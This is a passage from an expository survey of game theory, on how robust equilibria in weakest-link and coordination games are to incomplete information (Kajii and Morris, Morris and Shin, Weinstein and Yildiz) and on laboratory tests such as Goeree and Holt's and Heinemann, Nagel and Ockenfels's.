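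Oyama and Takahashi also give an equivalent test that is easier to apply. In this test, players switch from low to high one at a time, in an order drawn from a lottery. Each player's gain from switching is calculated as if those earlier in the order have switched and those later have not. All-low is robust exactly when no lottery over orders gives every player who switches an average gain of at least zero.

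In the running example, only the last player in the order gains, by 3, and every earlier player loses 1. Players therefore break even only if they are last at least a quarter of the time. Each player can be last that often in a group of three or four but not in a larger group, so all-low is robust only in groups of five or more.

For all-high, the players switch from high to low. Whoever goes first loses 3 and everyone after gains 1, so a player at least breaks even by going first no more than a quarter of the time. Everyone can meet this condition only in groups of four or more, so all-high is robust only in groups of up to three.

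| Players | Sum of p values, all-high | Sum of p values, all-low | Highest potential | Robust outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | All-high | All-high |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | All-high | All-high |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Tie | None |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | All-low | All-low |

If the order is completely random, each player is last with probability 1/n, the same probability that produces the cutoff a/n in a global game. The two approaches also agree when players have different costs. A player breaks even by switching to high only if their probability of being last is at least their own cost ratio. All-low is therefore robust if the cost ratios add up to more than one, and all-high is robust if they add up to less, as in Basteck and colleagues' result for noisy estimates. Unlike that result, this one doesn't require the assumption that the players observe the same uncertain number.

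The lotteries can also be used to build a nearby game in which an outcome fails. Suppose three players get consecutive numbers in a random order. The lowest number is drawn so that players can infer little about it from their own numbers. Players with the numbers 1 and 2 are committed to high effort. A player who sees 3 or more has a chance of about one third of having the highest number in the group. If everybody with a lower number chooses high, high effort is worth about 0.33 to this player. The same reasoning applies to each number in turn, so every player chooses high effort and all-low disappears.

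With four players, neither outcome is robust because the cost is exactly at the cutoff. Two variants of the definition deal differently with such ties:

- Haimanko and Kajii's approximate robustness, from 2016, also accepts behaviour in the nearby game from which players could gain only a tiny amount by deviating. Both all-high and all-low pass with four players, since each would be robust if the cost were very slightly lower or higher.
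- Strict robustness, which Stephen Morris and others introduced in 2023, is more demanding. It also lets the usual payoffs differ slightly from the model's. Neither outcome passes with four players, but all-high still passes with three and all-low with five.

### Contests between weakest-link groups

Research teams, alliances and sports teams often depend on their weakest member when they compete. Bosco, Gilli and Sorrentino (2024) study such a contest between two groups of two in *A Max-Min Two-Group Contest with Binary Actions and Incomplete Information*. Each person either makes an effort, at a cost of 1, or does nothing. A group's score is the lower of its members' efforts. The group with the higher score wins a prize worth v to each member, and a tie gives each group an even chance.

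Whatever the other group does, a group's chance of winning is 50 percentage points higher if both its members make an effort than if either does not. Each group therefore plays its own weakest-link game with a = v/2 and b = 1. A prize of 8 gives the payoffs of the running example, apart from an amount that depends only on the other group's effort. When v is above 2, there are four strict equilibria, because each group can coordinate on high or low effort.

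Bosco and colleagues first let each person see a noisy estimate of the prize. This game has one cutoff equilibrium, in which people make an effort if their estimate is above 4. It also has an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort, as in the running example when only the benefit is uncertain. When the cost is uncertain instead, and some people might enjoy the effort, only a cutoff equilibrium remains.

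They describe the no-effort equilibrium as robust in Kajii and Morris's sense because nobody gains by deviating from it, whatever their estimate of the prize. This shows that it survives noise about the prize, but Kajii and Morris's test also allows rare cases with quite different payoffs. In a group of two, the no-effort equilibrium is p-dominant with p = 1 − 2/v for each member, and the two p values sum to less than one only if v is below 4. If v is 8 and one member very occasionally enjoys effort, high effort can spread through the group as it did in the electronic mail game with a cost of 1.

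For prizes above 4, the robust outcome is therefore that all four people make an effort. Each group still wins half the time, so with a prize of 8 each person gets 3 on average, compared with 4 if nobody had made an effort. In a contest, solving the coordination problem inside each group can leave everybody worse off.

### Games with no robust equilibrium

In the running example, only a tie prevents a robust outcome, and a tiny change in the cost breaks the tie. Kajii and Morris found other games in which no equilibrium is robust, even after small changes in payoffs.

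In their example, three players each choose heads, tails or a safe option that always pays 1/4. The players are arranged in a circle, and each player's opponent is the next one along. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the opponent chooses the other side, −1 if the opponent chooses the same side, and 0 if the opponent plays safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for all three to play safe. This equilibrium is strict, and therefore essential, trembling-hand perfect, proper and stable.

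Suppose one player is committed to heads in two very rare states. The player who faces this opponent cannot tell those states from a third that is no more likely than either of them, and so is at least two thirds sure of facing heads. Tails is then worth at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is more than the safe option. The next player in the circle is at least two thirds sure of facing tails and chooses heads. The same reasoning continues around the circle without end, so nobody ever plays safe, however rare the original states are.

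As those states become rarer, the players' choices approach an even mix of the six combinations in which the three coins don't all match. Each player gets 1/3 on average, so the doubt makes everybody better off than at the Nash equilibrium. This limit is not robust either, because a slightly different set of nearby games leads to different frequencies.

Every choice in the chain is better than its alternatives by at least 1/12, so the argument still works if all the payoffs change a little. The games without a robust equilibrium therefore include an open set, meaning that any game with payoffs close enough to those of a game in the set also lacks a robust equilibrium. Harsanyi's result that almost all games are free of fragile equilibria does not help here, because it covers only small changes in payoffs that everyone knows.

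Kajii and Morris did not intend robustness as a new refinement for choosing one equilibrium in every game. If a game has a robust equilibrium, economists can be fairly confident that it remains a possible outcome when their model is slightly wrong. If it has none, the outcome depends on details of the players' information that an analyst might consider negligible, and predicting it requires studying what the players believe about each other's beliefs.

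A robust equilibrium may not be the game's only equilibrium. With five players and exactly the original payoffs, all-low is robust, but all-high is still an equilibrium. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019), in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, call an equilibrium strongly robust if every equilibrium of every nearby game is close to it. They prove, under some continuity conditions on payoffs, that an equilibrium can be strongly robust only if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of choices that players would follow if a mediator drew one combination and privately told each player their part. All-high and all-low are both correlated equilibria, so the weakest-link game has no strongly robust equilibrium at any cost between 0 and a.

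Rubinstein and others had argued that real people might ignore long chains of beliefs and behave as if payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris replied that people with limited reasoning need not behave this way. A sensible rule might be to play the best equilibrium if somebody announces the payoffs publicly, and otherwise to play an equilibrium that holds whatever the details of the situation, if there is one. Five players following this rule would choose high effort after a public announcement and low effort without one. In the game with coins and a safe option, the rule doesn't specify a choice without an announcement, and Kajii and Morris expected people to try to outguess each other.

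### Models that already include private information

Kajii and Morris's test starts from a model in which payoffs are common knowledge. Many models already include private information, and the analyst may have described that information slightly incorrectly. *Incomplete Information Robustness*, by Morris and Ui, extends the test to these models.

In the main example, two players each choose between two actions, and two states are equally likely. Both players do better by matching actions in one state and by choosing different actions in the other. Neither player learns the state, so every combination of actions gives each player an average payoff of 1/2, and any behaviour is an equilibrium.

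Morris and Ui then construct a nearby game with a rare third state in which player 1 always prefers the same action. The players get information like that in the electronic mail game, and each still thinks the two main states almost equally likely. A chain of reasoning from the rare state leaves only one equilibrium. As the third state becomes rarer, the players nearly always match or differ as they should, so each gets a payoff close to 1. No equilibrium of the original model gives payoffs near 1, because its players cannot link their actions to the state.

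Morris and Ui therefore look for robust predictions in a larger class of outcomes. They imagine a device that privately recommends an action to each player. A player learns nothing new about the state or the other player's information from their own recommendation, but the recommendations together can depend on both. In the example, the device recommends matching actions in one state and different actions in the other, and each player gets a payoff of 1 when both follow it. Morris and Ui prove that, in games with a potential, the set of these outcomes with the highest average potential is robust.

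If the players' choices also reinforce each other and a single ordinary equilibrium has the highest average potential, that equilibrium is robust and the device is unnecessary. Morris and Ui apply this result to a two-player game with noisy signals about payoffs, in which neither action is ever dominant, so iterated elimination cannot start. Always choosing the risk-dominant action is still the robust equilibrium.

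## How the kind of information decides the answer, from 2001

Private estimates can select one equilibrium because they leave players unsure what the others have seen. Morris and Shin make this precise for two players whose only information about the cost of effort is a private estimate with a normally distributed error. No matter how small the errors are, a fact such as "the cost is below 3" is never common p-belief for any p above 1/2, because a player whose estimate is barely low enough to support the fact sees a 50% chance that the other player's estimate is too high. A public announcement, which each player knows the other has heard, restores some of this shared belief, so several equilibria become possible again.

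### A public average next to private estimates

Morris and Shin describe people deciding whether to invest, but with two players their model is a weakest-link game with two effort levels. Suppose a = 4 and the cost of high effort varies around an average that both players know. Each player also has a private estimate of the cost. Let τ be the standard deviation (typical distance) of the cost from its public average, and σ the standard deviation of the errors in the private estimates, both as shares of the benefit a.

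Each player combines the public average with their own estimate and chooses high if the resulting expected cost ratio is below some cutoff k. At the cutoff, a player is indifferent, so k must equal the probability that the other player chooses high. If y is the public average of the cost ratio, this gives

k = Φ(√γ·(k − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴)·(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the public average carries almost no information, γ is close to zero and k is 1/2, the global-game cutoff of a/n. If γ is large, a player whose expected cost is a little above the average is confident that the other player expects a lower cost. A cutoff well above the average can then be an equilibrium because nearly everybody chooses high, and so can a cutoff well below it because nearly everybody chooses low.

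Morris and Shin prove that there is only one equilibrium, whatever the public average, if γ is at most 2π. Up to that value, the right side of the equation never rises faster than the left side, so the two can be equal only once. Above it, some public averages lead to several equilibria. (Hellwig did a related exercise for a model of currency attacks.) For a = 4, the condition limits the errors in the private estimates as follows:

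| Standard deviation of the cost around its public average | Largest standard deviation of private errors that guarantees one equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.035 |
| 0.04 | 0.0014 |

When the public average becomes ten times more accurate, the private estimates must become about a hundred times more accurate to keep the equilibrium unique.

Suppose the public average is 1 and both standard deviations are 0.20. The equation has three solutions, with cutoff costs of almost 0, about 0.79 and almost 4. Players almost always choose low when the cutoff is near 0 and high when it is near 4. Private noise of this size therefore does not eliminate either all-high or all-low.

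Even when there is only one equilibrium, public information has a large effect. Suppose the public average is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.20 around it, and the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. A player whose private estimate is also 2 is then indifferent. If the public average rises by 0.10, this player's estimate of the cost hardly changes, and a private estimate lower by 0.001 would offset that change. But the other player also knows the average has risen and is now less likely to choose high. To be indifferent again, the first player needs a private estimate lower by about 0.13, roughly 130 times as much.

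Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier and think it may explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements. They also cite Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising, which is unusually expensive per viewer. Chwe found that the firms that pay this premium for a large audience sell products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers that need compatible software. Battery makers do not pay it. This is only indirect evidence, since Chwe had to judge beforehand which products involve coordination.

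The public average can still affect players' choices even when they give it almost no weight in estimating the cost. Morris and Shin let both kinds of information become more accurate, with σ shrinking in proportion to τ². There can then be one equilibrium throughout, while players give the public average less and less weight. When the proportion is set so that γ approaches π, a pair facing a true cost of 1 ends up choosing high effort if the public average was below about 2.52 and low effort if it was above. A global game without public information would always select high effort for this pair.

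Prices are a common source of public information, because traders act on their private estimates and everybody can see the resulting price. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that this can bring back multiple equilibria. More accurate private estimates make the price more accurate too, and the public information can improve fast enough to outweigh the private information. Suppose the price is the pair's only public information and its error always has twice the standard deviation of a private error. Then γ rises above 2π once the standard deviation of the private errors falls below about 0.30, so better private information makes the outcome harder to predict.

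### Any rationalizable choice can become the only one

In all these examples, the analyst knows how the players' information arises. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, asked what an analyst can predict without knowing this. They use rationalizability, a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium. A choice is rationalizable if it survives repeated removal of choices that are not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining choices. In the seven-effort game with a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, every effort from 1 to 7 is rationalizable, because each is the best reply if the others choose it.

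Economists call a player's complete list of beliefs a type. The first level contains the player's beliefs about the payoffs, the second contains the player's beliefs about what the others believe about the payoffs, and so on without end. Two types are close if they agree, or nearly agree, on the first k levels for a large k. Closeness is defined this way because an analyst could at best learn a finite number of levels, and probably with some error.

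Weinstein and Yildiz assume that the set of possible payoffs is rich, meaning that each choice is strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. They prove that if a choice is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types, there are types arbitrarily close to that type for which it is the only rationalizable choice. It remains the only one after any sufficiently small further change in beliefs.

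To see how this works for effort 4, suppose that one type of player is certain that anybody who chooses exactly 4 gets a bonus of $1. No other effort can make up for losing the bonus, so 4 is dominant for this type. The next type is certain that there is no bonus, and also certain that all the others are of the type that believes in it. This player expects the others to choose 4 and therefore does the same. We can continue the chain for as long as we like:

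| Type | What the player is certain of | Levels of belief that agree with common knowledge of the original payoffs | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choosing 4 earns a bonus | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | There is no bonus, and the others are all type 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | There is no bonus, and the others are all type 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | There is no bonus, and the others are all type 49 | 50 | 4 |

A player of type 50 knows the original payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on for 50 levels. Such a player's beliefs match those of a player for whom the payoffs are common knowledge until the 51st level. Yet effort 4 is the type 50 player's only rationalizable choice, whether in a pair or in a group of 15.

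The chain does not require players to be certain about each other. At a cost ratio of 1/2, effort 4 is the only best reply for anyone more than 50% sure that all the others will choose 4. The chain therefore still holds if each type is, say, 60% sure of facing the previous one, and it continues to hold after small further changes in beliefs.

We can build a similar chain for any effort from 1 to 7 by moving the bonus, and we can use different chains for different players. If one member of a pair is at step 50 of the chain for effort 7 and the other is at step 50 of the chain for effort 1, the only rationalizable choice is 7 for the first and 1 for the second. These choices do not form an equilibrium of the original game. Under the payoffs of the 1990 experiment, the first player earns $0.10 and the second earns $0.70.

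Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that refinements add no robust predictions. A prediction survives every small change of this kind only if it holds for all rationalizable choices, and an analyst could make such a prediction without the refinement. Fudenberg and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about refinements that keep every strict equilibrium, but Weinstein and Yildiz's result also covers criteria that reject some strict equilibria, such as risk dominance. In the weakest-link game, an analyst can safely predict the lowest effort if effort costs more than its benefit. When the cost is between zero and the benefit, no prediction about effort is safe, not even that everybody will choose the same level.

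The theorem also suggests another way to think about games with several possible outcomes. Types with only one rationalizable choice form an open and dense set, so every type has such a type arbitrarily close to it. Common knowledge of the payoffs lies on the border between regions that each have a different effort as the only rationalizable choice. In Weinstein and Yildiz's view, a model with many outcomes simplifies many more detailed situations, each with a single outcome. They warn, however, that types with several rationalizable choices are not necessarily improbable.

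### Levels of belief and prior probability

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem is consistent with Kajii and Morris's earlier proof that some equilibria survive every unlikely change in payoffs, because the two results define a small change differently. Kajii and Morris require the original payoffs to have a high prior probability, meaning they are likely before anyone has learned anything. Weinstein and Yildiz compare the beliefs of particular types and do not require those types, or the original payoffs, to be likely beforehand.

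This matters even with two players. Raising the cost of effort in the seven-effort game from 0.10 to 0.12 makes the cost ratio 0.6. Everybody choosing 1 is then robust in Kajii and Morris's sense, but the chain for effort 4 still works because each type is certain about the next.

Now suppose the players share a prior, so they initially agree on how likely every situation is. In 1% of situations, player 1 privately gets a bonus for choosing 4. Everybody else chooses 1 unless they have a reason not to. Raising effort from 1 costs at least 0.12 and brings at most 0.20 if the other player has also raised theirs. A player with the ordinary payoffs therefore raises effort only if at least 60% sure that the other player has.

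The bonus can then affect only a few situations, as with the rare case in the three-player example. For every 60 situations in which one player has switched away from effort 1, the other can be led to switch in at most 40 more. Each step therefore adds at most two thirds as many situations as the one before, and the total is at most 3%, three times the original 1%. Both players choose 1 in at least 97% of situations.

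The distant types in Weinstein and Yildiz's chain can exist here, but they must be rare. Even if each step adds as much as it can, the tenth step accounts for less than 0.02% of situations.

The bonus must therefore have a prior probability of at least one third for effort 4 to spread to every situation at this cost. Weinstein and Yildiz use a version of the electronic mail game that meets this requirement. Applied to the weakest-link game, their version gives player 1 the bonus half of the time. When there is no bonus, the players' computers exchange messages, each with a 50% chance of getting lost. A player 2 who has received nothing is two thirds sure that player 1 has the bonus, and so chooses 4. Everyone further along in the exchange is also two thirds sure that the other player is one step back and will choose 4. This is more than the required 60%, so they choose 4 too.

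After ten messages, a player's first ten levels of belief in this game match those under common knowledge of the original payoffs. This is a small change by Weinstein and Yildiz's measure, but a large one by Kajii and Morris's, because there was a 50% chance of different payoffs.

An analyst who knows the prior can use it to judge which type a player probably is. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the original payoffs are common knowledge and a 1% chance that the players are in the mail game. If player 2's beliefs agree with common knowledge for ten levels, the odds that this player is in the mail game are about one in 100,000. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that refinements can help in such a case, because the types that upset the prediction are so improbable.

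Kajii and Morris's result depends on the players having the same prior. In their working paper, they give a two-player example in which the limit on spreading disappears when the priors differ. In a version with 200 numbered situations, player 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Player 2 recognises 1 and 200 but cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. Player 1 gets a bonus for effort 4 in situations 1 and 2 only. Beforehand, player 1 is nearly sure that the number is odd and player 2 is nearly sure that it is even, but both think the chance of a bonus is 1%.

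When the situation is 2 or 3, player 2 is nearly sure that it is 2. Player 1 has the bonus in situation 2 and chooses 4, so player 2 also chooses 4. When the situation is 3 or 4, player 1 is nearly sure that it is 3, where player 2 chooses 4, so player 1 also chooses 4. The same reasoning continues up to situation 200. Both players therefore choose 4 in every situation, although both were 99% sure that there would be no bonus. Weinstein and Yildiz report that if Kajii and Morris's definition did not require a shared prior, a game could have a robust equilibrium only if all players but one had a dominant choice.

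### Which changes are reasonable

The choice between the two measures depends on where the players' beliefs come from. If a computer draws the payoffs from a list that everybody has seen, there is a real prior and the players can use it, as Kajii and Morris assume. Weinstein and Yildiz study situations without such a draw, where each player simply has beliefs about the payoffs and about the other players. In their view, the prior is then only a way to write the beliefs down, and an analyst cannot check how much probability it gives to the original payoffs.

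Morris and Shin acknowledge a similar difficulty with global games. The theory drops the assumption that payoffs are common knowledge, but it assumes that everybody knows exactly how the noisy estimates arise. They find this second assumption hard to defend literally and see the noise mainly as a manageable way to produce rich beliefs about other players' beliefs.

The theorem's other assumption, that any choice could be dominant, is also open to dispute. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this assumption essentially relaxes all common knowledge about payoffs, which in many settings is an unnecessarily demanding test. The construction for effort 4, for example, requires somebody to think it possible that choosing exactly 4 earns a bonus, which is a strange thing to suspect about a task where effort is tiring.

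Suppose everybody knows that each unit of effort costs the same, and only the size of that cost is uncertain. Effort 1 is dominant if the cost is high enough, and effort 7 is dominant if people enjoy the effort. No effort in between is ever dominant, and a chain of beliefs cannot make one the only rationalizable choice. If the others each choose 1 or 7, every extra unit of effort brings the same expected gain or loss, so 1 or 7 is always a best reply. This common knowledge therefore removes the intermediate efforts from the outcomes that Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem allows, but doubts about the cost can still single out either 1 or 7.

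Common knowledge of payoffs may do less to protect predictions when people play repeatedly. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz study games without a fixed last round. They show that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone, there are types close to the original ones for which those are the only rationalizable payoffs. This is true even if those types believe it is common knowledge both that the same game is repeated and how much the players value later rounds.

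### Information that players choose

Another way to narrow down the possible changes is to ask what information people would want. Morris and Yang's *Coordination and Continuous Choice* (2016) studies a game with very many players in which investing pays off only if enough others invest, and how many are enough depends on an unknown number. Before deciding, players can buy any information about this number, and better information costs more. A player's plan is then a probability of investing for each possible value.

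If information were free, the best plan would jump from never investing to always investing at the value where investing becomes worthwhile. Morris and Yang prove that there is one equilibrium if the cost of information leads players to choose gradual plans instead, a property they call continuous choice, and several if players choose plans that jump. Continuous choice holds when nearby values are hard enough to tell apart compared with distant ones, and it can hold even as the cost of all information becomes extremely small.

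The same reasoning applies to the running example if the cost of effort is the unknown number. Suppose everyone in a group chooses high effort at costs up to some c and low effort at higher costs. High effort is then worth 4 − c to each player just below c and −c just above it. No player gains by moving their own switching point in either direction, so any c between 0 and 4 gives an equilibrium.

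Suppose that each player's probability of choosing high falls gradually from 1 to 0 around c, and that the players' information is independent once the cost is given. A player who shifts their whole plan towards slightly higher costs chooses high a little more often in the range where the probability is falling. Over that range, the others' probability of choosing high takes every value from 1 to 0, and the chance that all n − 1 choose high averages 1/n. The shift is therefore worth 4/n − c, provided that it hardly changes the price of the information. Everybody wants to move up if this is positive and down if it is negative, so only c = 4/n is an equilibrium. This is the same cutoff as in the global game, but it doesn't depend on assuming that players see noisy estimates.

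Players prefer a gradual plan to one that jumps at a single cost if the gradual plan saves enough on information. A plan that changes gradually over a narrow band of costs leads to mistakes within the band, and the loss is roughly proportional to the band's width. Suppose the saving is proportional to the square root of the width. When the band becomes a hundred times narrower, the loss shrinks by a factor of 100 but the saving shrinks only by a factor of 10. For a narrow enough band, the saving therefore exceeds the loss however cheap information is, and nobody chooses a jump. If the saving is instead proportional to the square of the width, it shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and players choose a jump once information is cheap enough.

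Earlier models let players choose only how precise a noisy estimate to buy. No such estimate allows a plan that jumps, so Morris and Yang say that these models assumed uniqueness rather than derived it. Yang had instead allowed any kind of information, priced it by how much it reduced entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and found several equilibria. Under that measure, telling a cost of 1.99 from one of 2.01 is as easy as telling 0.50 from 3.50. Morris and Yang warn against using the measure in games for this reason, although it may do little harm in models of a single decision-maker.

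They present their result as one answer to Weinstein and Yildiz because it derives the players' information from the cost of acquiring it. The analyst must still know something about that cost. People who judge a load by lifting it can tell 10 kilograms from 30 far more easily than 10.0 from 10.1, so the condition for a single equilibrium is plausible for them. People who read the weight from a label can tell both pairs apart equally well, so all-high and all-low may both remain equilibria.

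## Laboratory tests of the perturbation theories, from 2000

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to find out what players know about the payoffs or each other. In the laboratory, experimenters control both, so they can change the cost of effort without changing the equilibria, or show each player a private estimate instead of the true payoffs.

### Raising the cost without changing the equilibria

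In the 1990 experiments, the large groups faced a cost ratio about seven times the cutoff of 1/n, and the pairs were exactly at the cutoff. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt chose costs above and below the cutoff.

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had 50 students at the University of Virginia play a two-person weakest-link game once. Each student chose a whole number from 110 to 170 and received the lower of the pair's two numbers, minus a cost per unit of their own number, which was 0.1 in one version and 0.9 in the other. At a cost of 0.1, a student who chooses 170 instead of 110 gains 54 if the partner chooses 170 and loses 6 if the partner chooses 110. At a cost of 0.9, the gain is 6 and the loss is 54. Most students chose at or near 170 when the cost was 0.1, and the most common choice was 110 when it was 0.9.

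Nash equilibrium cannot account for this difference. At both costs, the best reply is to match the partner, so any whole number from 110 to 170 is a strict equilibrium if both players choose it. A theory based only on best replies must make the same prediction for both versions, whether it predicts one number or allows all 61. Payoff dominance selects 170 at both costs. A theory can explain the difference only if its predictions depend on how much a wrong guess costs.

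The students played each version only once, so they could not have learned their choices from earlier rounds of that version. The results therefore show that cost affects choices from the start, but not where a group would settle with practice.

For *An experimental study of costly coordination* (2005), Goeree and Holt ran six sessions of ten students each. The students played ten rounds with randomly drawn partners and could choose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions. Each student earned a cent per unit of the lower effort in the pair. They paid a quarter of a cent per unit of their own effort in three sessions and three quarters of a cent in the other three. In the first round, average effort was near the middle of the range at both costs, and choices did not differ significantly between the two. By the fifth round, they clearly differed.

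Goeree and Holt compared choices in the last three rounds with the predictions of the potential, which selects one end of the scale, and of the logit equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. They also ran two sessions in which twelve students played in random groups of three.

| Group | Cost per unit | Effort with the highest potential | Average in the logit equilibrium | Average in the last three rounds |
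|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.25 | 170 | 154 | 159 |
| Pairs | 0.75 | 110 | 126 | 126 |
| Groups of three | 0.10 | 170 | 154 | Stuck at the top after round seven |
| Groups of three | 0.50 | 110 | 129 | Close to 129 |

The potential gives the right direction in all four cases but is too extreme in three. The logit averages for pairs are closer, but Goeree and Holt estimated the noise level from the same three rounds, so these averages are not independent predictions. The test for groups of three is stricter, because they kept the noise level from the pairs. The logit prediction succeeded at the high cost. At the low cost, the students stopped varying their choices, which the logit equilibrium does not allow.

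That session supports Crawford's view that noise fades as players learn to predict each other. Two further twenty-round sessions with pairs support the view that noise persists, because the averages stopped moving towards the ends of the scale after round six or seven.

Results also differed between sessions. At the high cost, the three sessions for pairs ended with averages of 131, 112 and 135. The students in the session that ended at 112 had started lower than the others and became more pessimistic. With only three sessions at each cost, the statistical evidence is modest. If cost made no difference, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that the three low-cost sessions ended with the three highest averages.

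Goeree and Holt also tested groups of three whose payoff depended on the middle effort instead of the lowest. Final average efforts were 157 at an effort cost of 0.1, 136 and 138 in two sessions at 0.4, and 113 at 0.6, compared with logit predictions of 150, 140 and 130. Groups in the 1991 median experiments stayed where they began, but those experiments penalized distance from the median, which made every common choice an equilibrium. Goeree and Holt's game had no such penalty. If a player's two partners choose the same effort, the player can drop to 110, the bottom of the scale, without changing the median, so no common effort above 110 is an equilibrium.

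### Stag hunts with changing payoffs

In a global game, payoffs vary from one occasion to the next and each player observes them with a private error. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2000), in *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, varied the payoffs but let everybody see them. In their 75 stag hunts, joint success paid 370 points, and the safe choice paid a whole number of points drawn at random from 1 to 369. They also added a random amount to every payoff in each round. The risky choice is risk dominant when the safe payoff is below 185, and a global game with tiny private errors would predict the same choice. Both all-risky and all-safe are strict equilibria in every round.

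With practice, the subjects came to favour the better outcome even when the safe choice was risk-dominant. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated the experiment with twelve groups of eight students, who played each other in pairs. They counted a group as settled on a rule if at least 80% of its choices in the last fifteen rounds followed it. Eight groups settled on the payoff-dominant choice, and four of these always followed it. No group settled on the risk-dominant choice or the safe one.

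When payoffs vary publicly, subjects tend to learn a simple rule of aiming for the better outcome, and they apply it even when the safe choice pays nearly as much. They do not learn a cutoff at 185. Nobody had private information, so the design does not test global games, but it shows that varying the payoffs is not enough to produce the cutoff.

The experiment began when Van Huyck bet Cooper five dollars that groups who had learned this rule in stag hunts would also choose high effort in a weakest-link game. Two groups of eight settled on the better outcome in the stag hunts, which they played in pairs, but quickly switched to the safe choice when all eight played a weakest-link game together. Cooper and Van Huyck point out that a player in a pair needs only one other person to follow the rule, whereas a player in the weakest-link game needs all seven others to follow it.

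In the full experiment, the groups then played games in which each player wanted to match a particular choice among those of the other seven players, such as the lowest or the third lowest. This target changed each round. Groups that had played stag hunts chose higher numbers than groups that had not, and the difference was largest when the target was one of the lowest choices. Subjects with the same payoffs can therefore behave differently because of what they played before, which is inconsistent with all the selection rules based on payoffs.

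### Private estimates against public numbers

*Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002) tests directly whether private noise moves play to the predicted cutoff. Its game models traders who can force a central bank to devalue its currency if enough of them sell it. The experimenters described the game neutrally to 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

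Each of the 25 sessions had fifteen participants, who each chose between A and B in ten separate situations per round. A paid a fixed amount, either 20 or 50. B paid Y, a number drawn at random between 10 and 90, if enough people chose B, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In the harder version, all fifteen had to choose B when Y was 20, nine when it was 44 and five when it was 60. In 13 sessions, everybody saw Y. In the other 12, each person saw a private number within 10 of Y, with every such number equally likely. After eight rounds, the fixed payment changed from 20 to 50 or from 50 to 20 for eight more rounds.

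When everybody sees Y, a group can coordinate on any switching point between the fixed payment and about 75. When each player sees a private number instead, there is only one equilibrium, with a single switching point. In the harder version with a fixed payment of 20, this point approaches 44 as the noise vanishes. At 44, B succeeds if nine people choose it. A player who considers every possible number of other B-choosers equally likely then gives B a 7/15 chance of success and an expected payoff of about 20.5, slightly more than the fixed payment. Just below 44, B needs ten people, and its expected payoff falls to about 17.6.

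For groups without previous experience, the average values of Y above which B succeeded were as follows:

| Fixed payment and version | Payoff-dominant switching point | Predicted with private numbers | Observed when all saw Y | Observed with private numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easier | 20 | 32.4 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| 20, harder | 20 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50, easier | 50 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
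| 50, harder | 50 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

Private noise raised the switching point in all four cases, as the theory predicts, but not by much. In the last row, it closed only about 2 points of the 13-point gap between the result with public information and the prediction. After allowing for other differences between sessions, Heinemann and colleagues put the average effect at about 2.5 points. The averages in the two rows for the easier version are less reliable because each comes from only two sessions.

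The theory did better at predicting how play responded to the payoffs. A higher fixed payment raised the switching point, and so did the harder version, whether or not the players saw Y. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), likewise reports that behaviour changed with the payoffs in the direction the global-game solution predicts. With public information, play departed from that solution towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

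In theory, public information allows many equilibria, but in these experiments it did not make the outcome noticeably harder to predict. When everybody saw Y, a single switching point separated failures from successes in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 9 of 24 with private numbers. Some of this difference arises simply because a private number can be wrong by up to 10. The variation between sessions was about the same in both conditions. Groups that saw Y earned more.

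The order of play also mattered. When the fixed payment was 20, groups that had already played with 50 switched to B about 5 points earlier than groups that had not. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that subjects first learned how far above the fixed payment they needed to go, then carried that margin over to the new game. A theory in which the cutoff depends only on the current payoffs predicts no difference between the two orders.

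The private errors also spanned a quarter of the range of Y, so the experiment tests the equilibrium at that noise level, not in the limit as the noise vanishes. Subjects probably did not reach their choices through repeated elimination. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reasoned through at most about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. Subjects could instead have assumed that each of the others would choose B with some fixed probability, an assumption that fits the choices made when everybody saw Y.

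The effect of private noise was no clearer when subjects played in pairs. Heinemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter in which subjects reached the global-game equilibrium under both kinds of information. That equilibrium was also the safest one, so subjects may have chosen it out of caution.

Economists at Texas A&M University then gave stag hunts the payoffs that the theory of global games requires. Subjects played in groups of eight for 100 rounds. In each round, a subject made one choice and earned the average result of playing it against the seven others. The risky choice paid 500 against another risky choice and 100 against a safe one. The safe choice paid an amount that varied between 0 and 600, so each choice was sometimes dominant. Some groups saw this amount, and in the others each subject saw a private estimate of it.

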